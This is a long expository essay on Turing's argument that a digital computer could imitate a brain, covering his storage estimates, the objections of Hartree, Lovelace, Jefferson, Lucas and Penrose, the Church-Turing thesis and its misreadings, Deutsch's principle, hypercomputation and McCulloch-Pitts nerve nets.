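2. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and a program containing that machine's table, would give the same answers. The interrogator could not tell them apart, so the computer would do well too.
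3. Any other digital computer could imitate that computer on the same conditions.
4. It is therefore enough to ask about a single computer.

Turing asked whether one particular digital computer, C, could play the imitation game well if it had adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and the right program. A sceptic then has to argue that no program would work, or that nobody could build the necessary storage and speed, and cannot object that C is the wrong design of computer.

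Just before this, Turing had written that, "considerations of speed apart", there is no need to design new machines for new computing jobs. He was setting aside the time that one machine loses in imitating another. That time matters in the game, because an interrogator would recognise a computer that needed a year for each reply, so Turing included greater speed among the improvements to make to C. He showed equivalence only between computers that are already large and fast enough for the job.

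Newman pressed Turing on this in a radio discussion in January 1952. Newman said that a routine to make the Manchester computer find the best move in chess by analysing every variation would take only an hour or two to write, but thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that the question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty."

Turing used universality to reduce a question about all discrete state machines to one about a single computer, C. His replacement of the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game does not follow from universality. He proposed it because he considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion."

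### How much storage

Turing thought storage mattered more than speed of arithmetic. He told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that machines would need far more storage before they could show "any sort of genuine intelligence." Over the next four years he gave several figures for how much they would need. The table gives these in binary digits and compares each with the storage of the Manchester computer of 1950.

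| What the figure is for | Year | Binary digits | Multiple of Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer | 1950 | 165,000 | 1 |
| ACE as planned | 1947 | 200,000 | 1.2 |
| Store that he thought practicable with existing techniques | 1950 | 10 million | 60 |
| Imitating a brain | 1951 | At least 16.5 million | At least 100 |
| Playing the imitation game | 1950 | 1 billion | 6,000 |
| Brain, lowest estimate | 1947 and 1950 | 10 billion | 60,000 |
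| Brain, highest estimate | 1950 | 1 million billion | 6 billion |

Turing guessed that the planned ACE would have about as much memory as a minnow. For the imitation game, he said a billion binary digits would be enough, "at any rate against a blind man." That is about 125 megabytes, half of what he estimated was in the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a tenth of his lowest figure for the brain. His figure for the game was lower because he believed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking.

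In the radio talk, Turing gave a surprisingly low figure, saying only that imitating a brain would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times" as large as the Manchester computer. If he meant the computer he had described in 1950, that is a sixtieth of the storage he had forecast for the imitation game and about a six-hundredth of his lowest estimate for a brain. He may have meant the Ferranti Mark I, a commercially built successor that he began using in 1951, but its store would have had to be sixty times as large as the 1950 machine's for a hundred of them to hold a billion digits. More likely he was giving his listeners a safe minimum. The words "at least" make the talk consistent with the paper, but someone who heard only the talk would have thought the gap between existing computers and a brain much smaller than a reader of the paper would.

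All of these figures are uncertain. The highest and lowest estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100,000, and in 1950 Turing said only that he leaned toward the lower ones.

Turing worried less about speed. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he thought this left a "margin of safety" for losses of various kinds. But this compares one component with one cell, and nerve cells all work at once, whereas most computers of the time did one operation after another. If a program had to simulate each cell of a brain in turn, a component a thousand times faster than a cell could keep up with at most a thousand cells. The margin is therefore enough only if the program can reach the same results by a much shorter route.

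### A larger computer but not a more complicated one

In the talk, Turing claimed that imitating more and more complicated brains would require larger and larger computers, but not more complicated ones. He admitted that this might seem paradoxical.

This follows from the way U works, since a more complicated machine only needs a longer description on the tape. Turing said in 1947 that the complexity of the imitated machine is "concentrated in the tape." In 1948 he concluded that engineers need not build different machines for different jobs, because the "office work" of programming one universal machine would replace that labour.

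Turing had also checked whether enlarging a real computer is so simple. As it stood in September 1947, the ACE used nine binary digits to specify a place in its memory, enough to distinguish only 512 places. For a store a thousand times as large, he suggested dividing it into blocks and keeping a number to show which block was in use. If the store kept growing for ever, that number would eventually outgrow any space set aside for it, and he saw "no way out of the difficulty but to introduce a 'tape'." A brain with a fixed capacity does not raise this problem. His claim holds up well on this point, because thirty-four binary digits are enough to number ten billion places, so the computer would need longer addresses but no new principle.

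The complication must go into the program instead. Turing compared two men writing their autobiographies, one of whom has had a much more eventful life. That man needs more paper, which is at worst a technical or financial problem, and he has to think harder about what to say. The second difficulty would be worse if he were writing about something he knew nothing about, such as family life on Mars. Turing likened programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing that treatise on a desert island. There was not enough paper, and nobody would have known what to put on it, but he thought "it is something to know how to write."

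In 1950 Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce the billion or so digits he thought the imitation game required, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket." He concluded that some quicker method was desirable.

### Teaching instead of programming

The quicker method was to let the machine acquire most of its program by learning. Turing had said in 1947 that people wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", and that letting a computer alter its own instructions made this possible. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition but still produce useful results. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

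In his 1948 report, Turing treated the cortex of a newborn child as an "unorganised machine", one whose parts are connected largely at random. The simplest kind he described is a network of units, each in state 0 or 1 and taking input from two others. At each moment, a unit's new state is 0 if both of those units were previously in state 1, and 1 otherwise. Turing stated without proof that a modified network with enough units could act as a universal machine with limited storage, given the right initial conditions. Training might then turn a child's cortex into a universal machine, as setting the initial conditions does for the network.

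In the radio talk, Turing argued that a universal machine could imitate a brain, whereas in 1948 he had asked how a brain might become something like a universal machine.

Turing tried out the idea on paper with a different design, a machine whose table of rules had many entries missing. When the machine reached a gap, it filled it with a random, provisional entry. A "pain" signal erased all the provisional entries and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing trained one of these machines, with an added memory, into a universal machine, but he found the technique "perhaps a little disappointing." He first had to watch its behaviour for thousands of steps to work out its internal situations. Then he decided what the finished table should be, and rewarded or punished each choice until the machine had it. This was unlike teaching a child, because the teacher had already done most of the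 programming by working out the right table.

Turing did not think that a universal machine would be intelligent just because it was universal. A man with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows his instructions is in effect a universal machine. In Turing's account, if training completely converted a person's mind into such a machine, that person would obey the most ridiculous orders unflinchingly and then sink into a coma. He called this kind of obedience discipline. Intelligence also needed initiative, which he defined only as whatever intelligence required beyond discipline.

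By 1950 Turing had simplified the plan. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one for an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the first program could be short. This makes the premise about finding a program more believable, since every adult mind did develop from an infant's. But the plan depends on the child's brain being nearly blank, and Turing had no evidence for that. He acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

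In 1950 Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes of questions. When Newman asked in 1952 about a contest with no questions barred, Turing said that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance.

### Hartree, Lovelace and doing as one is told

Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who had done much to get British computers built, had been objecting to the phrase "electronic brain" since November 1946. He wrote to *The Times* about it and told the *Daily Telegraph* that the machine would always need much thought from its operator. He also thought the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism." Turing, interviewed for the same *Telegraph* article, thought that in perhaps thirty years asking the machine a question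 would be as easy as asking a person. Gonçalves traces the dispute, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, to their different ideas of what computers were for. Hartree valued their speed and was thinking of physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was thinking of biology and the mind.

In a 1949 book, Hartree argued that a computer only follows instructions, so "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by its designer and operator. He had discovered that Ada Lovelace made the same point a century earlier about Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the Engine made no claim to originality and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

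Turing had several answers to the objection that machines only follow orders. He agreed that it described how people used computers at the time, since a mathematician planned every calculation in advance and was happiest when nothing unexpected happened. But he did not think people had to use them that way. Even if a machine does only what people order it to do, they can give an order without knowing what will come of it, just as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. He said that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency." He thought that those who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

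Turing also used universality to answer Lovelace. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so if any discrete state machine can think for itself, the Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. Turing remarked that this probably did not occur to Lovelace or Babbage. The argument is valid but conditional. It shows that the Engine's design was no obstacle, but leaves open whether any discrete state machine can think for itself.

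Turing's reply about surprises refutes the claim that a program can produce only results its programmer foresaw, but it does not show that the unforeseen results will be intelligent. He wrote that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something senseless or apparently random.

Hartree and Turing disagreed less than the newspapers suggested. Hartree had gone on to say that whether one could build a machine that learns was "a stimulating and exciting question", and Turing quoted the passage and said he thoroughly agreed. Gonçalves thinks Hartree's criticism helped push Turing towards learning machines, since he finds no mention of machine learning by Turing before November 1946. The timing fits, but Turing may already have been moving towards the idea.

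### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, the professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, said in a lecture on 9 June 1949 that he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused. When *The Times* asked Turing for a comment, he replied that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

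Turing gave Jefferson a serious answer in 1950. He argued that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks." He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine says that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing did not think Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy trick.

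Another of Jefferson's objections bears on the first premise, that a brain is a calculating machine. He said that nobody can explain animals or men by studying "nervous mechanics in isolation", because hormones and emotion affect thought so much. He imagined a mechanical tortoise that might fool a human onlooker but would disappoint another tortoise as a mate. Gonçalves suggests that Turing used a man and a woman in his game to answer this, by showing that a player could learn to imitate behaviour that Jefferson attributed to sex hormones. That is possible, but Turing never mentioned the tortoise. A more direct reply would be to include the hormones in what the computer has to imitate. That would save the argument from universality, but the calculation would be longer because it would have to cover much of the body as well.

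Universality does not help against Jefferson's main objection. It concerns what a machine prints, and Jefferson's objection was that printing the right words is not enough. Turing's reply is a good point about evidence, since people judge one another's minds by what they say and do. But it does not show that a machine that gives the right answers has feelings, and Turing did not claim to have cleared up the mystery of consciousness. In the radio talk he said that a computer programmed to imitate a brain "will also be a brain", but in the next sentence said only that it will "behave like a brain." Later in the talk he allowed that people might have free will that never shows in their behaviour. In that case, he said, a machine would be "a mere sham" however well it imitated a man, and he did not know how anyone could ever decide whether this was so.

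## Whether computability theory shows that a brain can be simulated

In his 1951 argument, Turing assumed that calculation can in principle predict what a brain will do, or at least how likely it is to do each thing. Many later writers have wrongly treated this as something he and Church established in 1936. The mistake is easy to make because people use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for at least three different claims.

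| Claim | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can carry out any method that a person could carry out by rule with paper and pencil | Almost all logicians accept it |
| Thesis M | A Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate from finite data under a finite program | False for machines that one can merely describe, unknown for machines that physics allows |
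| Physical universality thesis | A universal machine can simulate any physical system, brains included | Unknown, and it depends on how exact the simulation must be |

The logician Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, named Thesis M in 1980.

### A box with a lamp

Suppose someone found a sealed box with a keypad and a lamp. When you type in the number of a Turing machine, the lamp lights if the machine will eventually stop and stays dark if it will run for ever. No Turing machine can get this right for every number, by an argument like the one about endless printing. (This is the halting problem. People usually credit it to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Martin Davis, probably in 1952.) If the Church-Turing thesis is true, no clerk can get it right for every number either. But that is no reason to think the box is impossible, because the thesis is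 only about what a clerk can compute.

If an ordinary computer were connected to the box and its program could consult it, the combined machine would follow a finite program one step at a time and could calculate things that no Turing machine can. If such a machine existed, Thesis M and the physical universality thesis would both be false, but the Church-Turing thesis would still be true. Turing described such machines in his doctoral thesis of 1938. He called the box an "oracle" and the machines O-machines, and he did not discuss how an oracle might work. Copeland points out in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that the brain might conceivably be an O-machine.

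Thesis M could also be true while the physical universality thesis is false. Suppose a counter next to a lump of radium prints 1 for every second in which it detects a decay and 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random, the probability that any Turing machine will print the same endless sequence is zero. But the radium is not calculating anything, so it is not a counterexample to Thesis M. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, mention random sequences as one reason why the physical claim fails if it covers everything a physical system might do.

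Turing's analysis of the clerk does not carry over to machines, because it relies on human limits. For example, a clerk changes only one symbol at a time, but John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, updates every cell at once, however large the grid. Gandy replaced these human limits with physical ones. As Arrighi and Dowek (2011) explain in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, he assumed among other things that a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information and that information travels at a limited speed. He then proved that no machine obeying his limits can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Whether the world obeys them is a question for physicists.

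### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland has collected examples of philosophers who conflated these claims, many of them in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that Turing had proved that his universal machine "can compute any function that any computer, with any architecture, can compute," but Turing had proved this only for Turing machines. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that Turing's results imply that a standard computer with enough memory and time can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever." No standard computer can display the lamp's responses, even though they are systematic.

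John Searle took Church's thesis to be that a digital computer can simulate "anything that can be given a precise enough characterization as a set of steps." He concluded that it could trivially simulate a brain. Copeland named this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy, which is the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or some theorem of Turing's or Church's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Searle is best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, so people on both sides of that dispute have made the mistake.

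Some of these quotations are nearly right if read generously. Dennett's is true of every computer built so far. Church once described effectiveness as "computability by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness." In the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Copeland took this to mean any machine that works as a human clerk does. That reading is possible but not obvious from the wording. Whatever Church meant, neither he nor Turing gave an argument in 1936 about machines or physical systems in general, so anyone who wants the larger conclusion has to argue for it.

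Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined several attempts to show from computability theory that a brain can be simulated. He distinguishes a modest physical thesis, which covers only systems that compute, from a bold one, which covers all physical systems. The modest thesis would show that if brains compute, they compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot, but it leaves open whether they compute at all. A brain might, like a stomach, work by physical mechanisms without computing.

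The bold thesis does cover brains, but random processes refute it and continuous ones make it hard even to state. Piccinini adds that it would be of little use to people who think computation explains the mind, since it would be just as true of stomachs. This is a good objection against them, but it does not affect Turing's argument. Turing needed a computer to be able to simulate a brain, much as it can simulate the weather, whether or not the brain itself computes anything.

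Dennett also argued, more carefully, that a theory that explains intelligence must not leave a smaller intelligent agent inside the head, so it has to break the mind down into parts whose tasks need no intelligence. These are tasks that "any fool can do", and the Church-Turing thesis covers what any fool can do by rule. Piccinini accepts this for theories in which the parts follow procedures. But a heart valve needs no intelligence and follows no procedure. If some parts of the mind work like valves, the thesis does not apply to them.

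In his radio talk, Turing listed the predictability of brains among his assumptions, so he did not commit the fallacy about them. He is easier to fault for his opening claim that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine. The claim is false if "calculating machine" includes O-machines, which Turing himself had invented. Copeland defends him on the grounds that he often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine, and in his 1947 lecture Turing explained that he was using "machine process" in that way. Radio listeners, however, could not have known about this usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence in his writings that he accepted Thesis M. Most likely he was thinking of calculating machines that people could actually build, for which the claim was reasonable but unproved.

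### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed, with reasons, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. A computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description. A simulation is perfect if nobody could tell the computer from the system by preparing both in corresponding ways and comparing the statistics of the results.

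A Turing machine cannot exactly simulate every system in classical physics. A pendulum, for example, can start from any angle in a continuous range. One could in principle list all the finite inputs to a Turing machine, but no list can include every angle in the range, so most starting angles have no input to represent them.

Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. Its bits can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1, and it has all the operations of a Turing machine plus eight that change a single bit. Each of these eight works rather like turning a dial through a fixed angle. The angle is an irrational multiple of a half-turn, so repeated turns eventually bring the dial as close as one likes to any position. By combining all its operations, the computer can approximate any change that quantum theory allows in a finite number of bits as closely as one likes.

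Deutsch used averages to get from "as close as one likes" to "perfectly". Suppose a system should give a certain result with probability 0.7071..., an irrational number, and the computer has one program that gives it with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.71. If the computer chooses the second program about 71 per cent of the time, the overall probability can be exactly right. This requires a coin with an irrational bias, which a quantum computer can make. Averaging would not work for a system perfectly isolated from its surroundings, because its behaviour lies at the edge of the range of possible behaviours. But Deutsch argued from the third law of thermodynamics that no real system is perfectly isolated.

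He concluded that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any quantum system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a limited number of distinguishable states). He also found that such a computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can therefore calculate the quantum computer's probabilities to any accuracy, though often very slowly.

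It is still an assumption that everything in nature is a system of this kind. Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better, but he thought the evidence was encouraging. He cited Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes, which implies that a region with a given surface area has only a finite number of distinguishable states. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, about the size of a head, the limit is roughly 10 to the power 68 binary digits. Turing's highest estimate for a brain was far lower, at 10 to the power 15.

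Quantum theory alone does not guarantee the principle. Its usual rules allow any change of a type called unitary, and one unitary change does the same job as the box with the lamp by flipping a bit if a given Turing machine stops and leaving it alone otherwise. In *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (1997), the physicist Michael Nielsen drew attention to such cases and concluded that either the Church-Turing thesis needs revision or nature permits only some of the changes that the mathematics describes. Arrighi and Dowek then proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem, so limits on the density and speed of information would exclude the troublesome changes. *The Dirac Quantum Automaton* (2012) works in the opposite direction, starting from a form of Deutsch's principle and deriving that information has a finite density and that interactions are local.

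Nobody has deduced the principle from the laws of physics. The column *Quantized* attributes this partly to the fact that physicists do not yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, which they would need to do to simulate the evaporation of a black hole. For most purposes, this gap has little bearing on simulating a brain.

Deutsch presented his principle as a better-defined version of Turing's thesis, and philosophers have objected. Copeland calls the principle a completely different claim. Christopher Timpson, in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, traces confusion about computation to Deutsch's idea that a physical principle underlies the thesis. They are right that the claims differ, but Deutsch did not commit the Church-Turing fallacy. He wrote that there is no reason in logic why physical laws should respect Turing's limits,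 and he treated his principle as an empirical one, like the conservation of energy. He also made the good point that people can add and multiply only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that do so, and that under other laws even addition might have been impossible to compute.

### Why Deutsch thinks machine intelligence must be possible

Deutsch was more confident in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "must be possible" because computation is universal. He reasoned that, given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as one likes. A brain is a physical object, so he concluded that some program can imitate one. Searle had likened the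 idea that the mind is a program to older comparisons of the mind with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replied that universality is not a metaphor, since it follows from the known laws of physics.

This is Turing's argument with a physical principle in place of the assumption that brains are predictable. That improves the argument, because there is independent evidence for the principle. But "must" is too strong, because Deutsch left the claim open in 1985 and nobody has since deduced it from physics. The argument does shift the burden of proof to anyone who denies that a computer could imitate a brain, who now has to suggest what in the brain goes beyond the physics that computers can already simulate.

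Deutsch thought that finding the program was mainly a philosophical problem, because nobody understood how people create new explanations. He also wrote that the field had made no progress in sixty years, a claim that can no longer be defended. He thought the answer might be short, because people can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so the necessary information must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. But those differences produce a human mind only together with everything the two species share, and a programmer might have to supply much of that too.

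### Whether people are universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch called people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. He argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that people can therefore think anything that an AGI can. All thinking is computation, he wrote, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Computers may differ in speed and memory, but he argued that technology can make these equal. He was answering the worry that people might one day be to machines as insects are to people.

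The obvious objection is that brains are finite. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether brackets match in sequences of any length, and nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it. Built-in habits of thought might also prevent people from ever having some ideas. Deutsch can answer that people have long used writing to extend their memories, and that someone with enough paper can carry out any program.

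But a person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. Someone could work through a huge calculation by rule and learn only the final number, and Turing's man with paper, pencil and eraser is a universal machine only while he obeys his instructions. If an explanation fills a warehouse with notes, perhaps the person and the warehouse together understand it, but the person alone may not. To show that people can understand everything an AGI can, Deutsch also needs something that universality does not provide, either that every explanation breaks down into pieces small enough for a human mind to hold, or a way to increase the mind's capacity.

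### Machines that would outdo Turing's

Copeland and Diane Proudfoot call any machine that could go beyond Turing's limits a hypercomputer. The simplest example is a Turing machine that keeps speeding up. Its first step takes a minute, its second half a minute, its third a quarter of a minute, and so on, so it can complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. To find out whether another machine ever stops, it writes 0 on a reserved square and starts imitating that machine. If the imitation stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two minutes, the square holds 1 if the other machine stops and 0 if it runs forever.

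No known mechanism could keep doubling its speed. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest have a version that uses general relativity instead. A computer stays on Earth and imitates the machine in question, while an observer travels into a large, slowly rotating black hole. Because gravity affects the passage of time, the endless future of the computer on Earth takes a finite time by the observer's clock. The computer sends a signal if the imitated machine stops. If no signal has come by a certain moment, the observer knows that the machine runs for ever. Németi says the observer would survive on a carefully chosen path. The computer on Earth would still need to last for ever and have unlimited memory.

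Examples like these show that Thesis M is not a truth of logic, but they are not evidence that any real system violates it. Copeland and Shagrir, who take hypercomputers more seriously than most, wrote in 2019 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe violates even the strongest physical thesis, though they thought it premature to call the thesis true. Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, suggests toning down claims to have "broken the Turing barrier". Piccinini sees little reason to think that something as small as a brain has access to the exotic kinds of space and time that hypercomputers need.

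A computer may be able to simulate a physical system even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how neighbouring particles in an idealised material interact, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy and the next one. This does not show that a computer cannot simulate such a material. A computer can imitate any Turing machine step by step, even though no program can predict for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop. Similarly, some questions about a brain's entire future might have no general method of solution even though a computer could simulate the brain for any length of time.

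### Continuous quantities

Neuroscientists usually describe nerve cells with continuous quantities, such as voltages, but a digital computer can store only a limited number of digits of each. This matters in principle because an exact quantity can hold unlimited information. Suppose the binary digits of some voltage listed the answers to the halting problem, with 1 in the nth place if the nth machine stops and 0 if it does not. A device that could read every digit would be a hypercomputer. Hava Siegelmann showed that idealised neural networks with exact real-valued constants can compute more than Turing machines in this way.

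The usual reply is that nothing in a brain could read the thousandth digit of a voltage, because the random motion of molecules obscures all but the first few digits. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards gave a subtler example in 1981 that does not depend on any such constant. They showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from conditions that a Turing machine can compute and then develop in a way that no Turing machine can compute. But according to Copeland and Shagrir, nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

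Chaos is a more practical difficulty, because small errors in simulating a chaotic system grow exponentially and the simulation soon diverges from the original. Piccinini concludes that it is "far from true" that computers can approximate every physical system by any demanding standard. He is right if the standard is to predict what a particular system will do. Turing asked only for the right sort of answer with the right probability. Noise in the brain makes that standard easier to meet, because the simulation doesn't have to calculate details that would have differed anyway if the same brain had faced the same situation twice.

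### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Another challenge comes from logic. In 1931 Gödel proved that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine could check, then some true statement cannot be proved from it. His example, usually called G, amounts to the claim that these rules do not prove G. If the rules did prove G, then G would be false. So if the rules prove only truths, they do not prove G, and G is true.

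The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. He claimed that if someone offered a machine as a model of his mind, he could work out the machine's G and see that it is true, although the machine could not prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994 and concluded that the physics of the brain must include something that no computer can simulate.

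The main reply is that Lucas can see that G is true only if he knows that the machine's rules are consistent. The machine can also prove that G is true if its rules are consistent. To go further than the machine, Lucas would have to show that a program as complicated as his own brain is consistent, and he gives no good reason to think he could. His own mind may even be inconsistent, as most people's are.

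Copeland has a different objection, that Penrose's argument may prove too much. The argument works just as well against a computer that has the box with the lamp, and against one with a more powerful box that can determine whether machines of the previous kind will stop, and so on without end. Penrose acknowledged this and found it alarming. He hinted that the physics of the mind might not match any such machine, but he did not explain how.

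Turing had thought about the problem long before Lucas. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland quotes a 1936 passage in which Turing considered a sequence of digits that no single method can generate. Turing thought people might still be able to calculate any given number of its digits if they found "an essentially new method" from time to time. According to Piccinini's *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (2003), Turing believed there was no upper limit to the number of mathematical truths that intelligent people could prove.

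Turing's conclusion was the opposite of Lucas's. In his 1947 lecture he said that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, and that the theorems do not limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. He wanted machines to learn new methods as mathematicians do. A learning program that runs without outside input is still a Turing machine with the usual limits, so the comparison is fairest if the machine, like a mathematician, also has teachers, colleagues and some luck.

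### What an intelligent imitation requires

Turing needed only a program that behaves intelligently, and uncomputable functions are less of an obstacle to that than they seem. A function is uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many cases. If the box with the lamp had to handle only a thousand machines, its answers would be a list of a thousand ones and zeros, and some program prints that list, even if nobody knows which. Only finitely many typed conversations can fit into a lifetime, so a finite table could give a sensible person's reply at every point in each of them, and a Turing machine could use that table. This would be true even if Penrose were right about physics.

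However, the table would be far too large to fit in the universe, and a similar table exists for anything that receives a limited number of messages and replies to them. The argument about brains is useful only if a much shorter program exists, and whether one exists depends on how brains work. There must be some level of detail, perhaps nerve cells and their signals, below which differences do not affect whether a person talks sensibly. A computer must also be able to reproduce what happens at that level, including how likely each event is.

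There is decent evidence for both. People continue to think sensibly while individual nerve cells misfire and die, so intelligence probably does not depend on the exact state of each one. Computer models are already crucial to the study of nerve cells, as Piccinini notes, and they are useful whether or not the cells themselves compute. But neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a simulation needs, which will determine how much computing power it requires.

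A simulated brain could diverge from the original within seconds and still hold an intelligent conversation, much as a weather program can produce a realistic year of London weather without predicting whether it will rain on a given day. Copying a particular person would take more detail. Whether the simulated brain would have a mind is a separate question. Writing a program that behaved intelligently without simulating a brain would not require any of these facts about nerve cells.

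## From computers as brains to thought as a program

In the 1940s some people thought that every computer was already doing a simpler version of what people do when they think, because brains and computers were both made of switches. On this view, a computer resembled a brain even if it wasn't simulating one. By the late 1950s the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) thought instead that only certain programs counted as thinking. Philosophers then argued about whether the right program would be enough to produce a mind, whatever it ran on.

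### Nerve cells as switches

The comparison with switches came mainly from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not. In their model, time passes in equal steps, and whether a cell fires depends on which of its inputs fired one step earlier. A cell that needs only one active input works as "or", a cell that needs two works as "and", and an input that silences a cell works as "not".

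They used such cells to explain an illusion. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, people feel heat, but if it stays there they feel cold. The net has a receptor for heat, a receptor for cold and some connecting cells, and it follows two rules:

- The person feels heat if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago.
- The person feels cold if the cold receptor fired both two steps ago and one step ago.

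When the cold lasts for a single step, only the first rule ever applies, so the person feels heat. When it lasts longer, the second rule applies first and the person feels cold. (By the same rules, a flash of heat follows when a long spell of cold ends.)

McCulloch and Pitts also proved that many details of the cells make no difference to what nets can do, except in timing. For example, an input might block a cell completely or only raise the number of active inputs the cell needs to fire, and nets of either kind can do the same things. A fixed net containing loops can even replace one whose connections change as it learns.

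Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts connected their nets with Turing's machines. A net that can read and write on a tape can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A net without a tape can compute only some of this, because it has a fixed number of states. They called the equivalence with Turing machines "a psychological justification of the Turing definition" of computability, and concluded that an organism can compute a number only if a Turing machine can. But their theorems are about idealised cells, so the conclusion about organisms holds only if real nerve cells are similar enough.

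Biophysicists were already modelling nerve cells mathematically in 1943, but according to Piccinini (2004), McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use Turing's notion of computation to explain how nerve cells might produce a mind. Their friend Jerome Lettvin recalled that neurobiologists ignored the theory, and that the people it inspired later took up AI.

### Giant brains

Von Neumann took more than notation from this paper. In the EDVAC report, he called the elementary circuits "neurons", the larger parts "organs" and the store "memory". In *Conjoined Twins*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh connects these words with von Neumann's other interests at the time. In early 1945, von Neumann was discussing plans for a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that organisms and machines are essentially equivalent. The society never formed, but its supporters relaunched the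 effort as cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals.

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, brought the comparison to the public in 1949 with *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, the first popular book on computers. He predicted that computers would soon match the human brain and eventually surpass it. He also expected them to translate languages, recognise speech and provide psychological therapy.

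Berkeley counted a machine as a brain even if it did none of this, as long as it could handle information, move it from one part of itself to another and control the order of its operations flexibly. His readers could build one at home by following his plans for Simon, which had two light bulbs, some relays and two homemade paper-tape readers.

Haigh explains why this seemed reasonable. Claude Shannon, an American engineer and mathematician, had shown that the algebra of "and", "or" and "not" describes telephone switches. McCulloch and Pitts had apparently shown that it also describes nerve cells. If so, a computer and a thinking person would differ only in complexity.

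Berkeley's argument is much weaker than Turing's. The pair of switches that control a staircase light obeys the same algebra, but nobody thinks the switches are a brain. The argument also does not use universality, since a machine as small as Simon could not imitate other computers.

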